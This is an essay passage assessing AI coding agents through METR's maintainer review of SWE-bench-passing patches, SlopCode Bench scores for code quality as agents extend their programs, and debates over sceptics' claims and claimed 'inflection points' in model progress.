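Even a sound test checks only whether a program works, but a project's maintainers also have to read its code and build on it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much difference this makes. Four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed changes, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Five models wrote the patches, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

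The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so even good code often fails a second review. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower than they did on the automatic tests. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass those tests.

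Some of the rejected patches were merely badly written, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The results hardly changed, so most of the rejections weren't over minor problems.

The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The study also stops just before the models that programmers praised. The last step it covers, from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved code quality. If Opus 4.5 continued that trend, users could have noticed a larger improvement than its test scores suggest, because they would have had less to correct. Nobody has repeated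 the study with Opus 4.5.

### How code holds up as agents extend it

A reviewer sees one change at a time, but bad design often causes trouble only later, when someone has to extend the code. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* tests for this with 36 programming projects divided into 196 stages. The agent builds a first version, then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. It gets a description of what the program should do, but no tests or design advice.

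The benchmark also measures the code itself. "Tangled code" in the table is the share of the program's complexity, weighted by function length, that sits in functions with more than ten possible paths through them. "Wasteful lines" are lines that duplicate others or match any of a list of clumsy patterns.

| Model and harness | Stage and all earlier ones solved | Stage solved | Core tests passed | Tangled code | Wasteful lines |
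|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Claude Code | 9% | 17% | 58% | 70% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex | 10% | 22% | 56% | 73% | 50% |
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 14% | 30% | 74% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 16% | 32% | 69% | 56% | 16% |

Opus 4.5 usually got the main function of each stage right but rarely handled every case, and in the strictest column one early mistake counts against all the later stages. The same compounding explains how a programmer could be delighted with an agent's first version and disappointed a month later. Almost a year of better models has raised the strictest score by only seven points.

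The newer models write less wasteful code, but the evidence on tangled code is mixed. GPT-6 Astra's figure rises to 70% at a lower reasoning setting, and three runs of GPT-5.4 ranged from 28% to 51%. The leaderboard has no human scores, so it doesn't show whether programmers would do better without tests or advice. The harness also affects results, as the Chinese model GLM-5.1 passed 40% of the core tests in Claude Code but 20% in OpenCode.

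Agents don't have to work under these conditions. Carlini's agents also began breaking old features, so he added automatic checks that stopped new code from doing so. Luu thinks thorough testing can replace human review altogether, but warns that when agents make hundreds of changes a day, anything without such a check gets worse quickly.

### Sceptics can be wrong in the same ways

Sceptical claims can go out of date quickly. Willison told an audience on 25 September 2026 that people still had a role in designing games that were fun, because in August two leading models had built him games that looked good but soon became dull. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 three days before the talk. A few weeks later he told the new model to make one of his games "a LOT more fun", and after 12 hours of testing and adjustment, he found that it had. Similarly, anyone who cites METR's first trial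 to argue that agents slow programmers down today is relying on results from tools of the first half of 2025.

Critics can also choose an unfair baseline. OpenAI's audit found that 59% of the SWE-bench Verified problems it examined were broken, but it examined only problems that a strong model kept failing, so the figure doesn't describe the whole benchmark. OpenAI also had something to gain from discrediting the test, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, as METR notes. But the evidence OpenAI published was just as embarrassing for its own model. Anyone who cites METR's study to argue that half of AI-written code is unusable should mention that the maintainers also rejected a third of the human patches.

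People who disagree about how useful AI is can both be right about their own work. Luu found that programmers disagreed sharply about whether AI writes good tests. Most of those who praised it had written no tests before, so even poor ones were a big improvement. Those who already tested carefully found the same kind of test worthless or marginally useful. Programmers can't settle whether "AI is good at testing" until each says what they are comparing it with.

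An enthusiastic tone isn't evidence against a claim either. Max Woolf, the former sceptic, complained that he couldn't describe how much better Opus 4.5 was "without sounding like an AI hype booster clickbaiting".

### A year of inflection points

In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) counts three so far. The first was the coding agents of November 2025. The second was Claude Fable 5 the following summer, which could work through almost any problem if he gave it a clear goal and the right tools. The third came in the autumn, when models became good at 3D modelling and games. He was still deciding whether Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was a fourth or "just another incremental improvement".

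If one person finds three turning points in a year, the first was probably not a unique break in AI progress. Each involved a different kind of work, as one would expect if models improve fairly steadily and more tasks become worth delegating. In September, Willison (2026) still explained the first turning point in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* by saying that before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly save him time.

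The later turning points don't show that the first was imaginary. Willison still considered Opus 4.5 important a year after its release, when the excitement of the launch had passed and he had much better models to compare it with. His memory of the details is less reliable, since by September he had swapped GPT-5.2 for GPT-5.1 as the other November model. He had also written and spoken about the November inflection point for most of a year, which would make the idea harder to drop.

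His uncertainty about Fable 5.2 points to a weakness in all such claims, because nobody has set a standard for what counts as an inflection point. Programmers could set their own by keeping a list of jobs that their current agent fails at and trying each new model on them, as Carlini did with his compiler.
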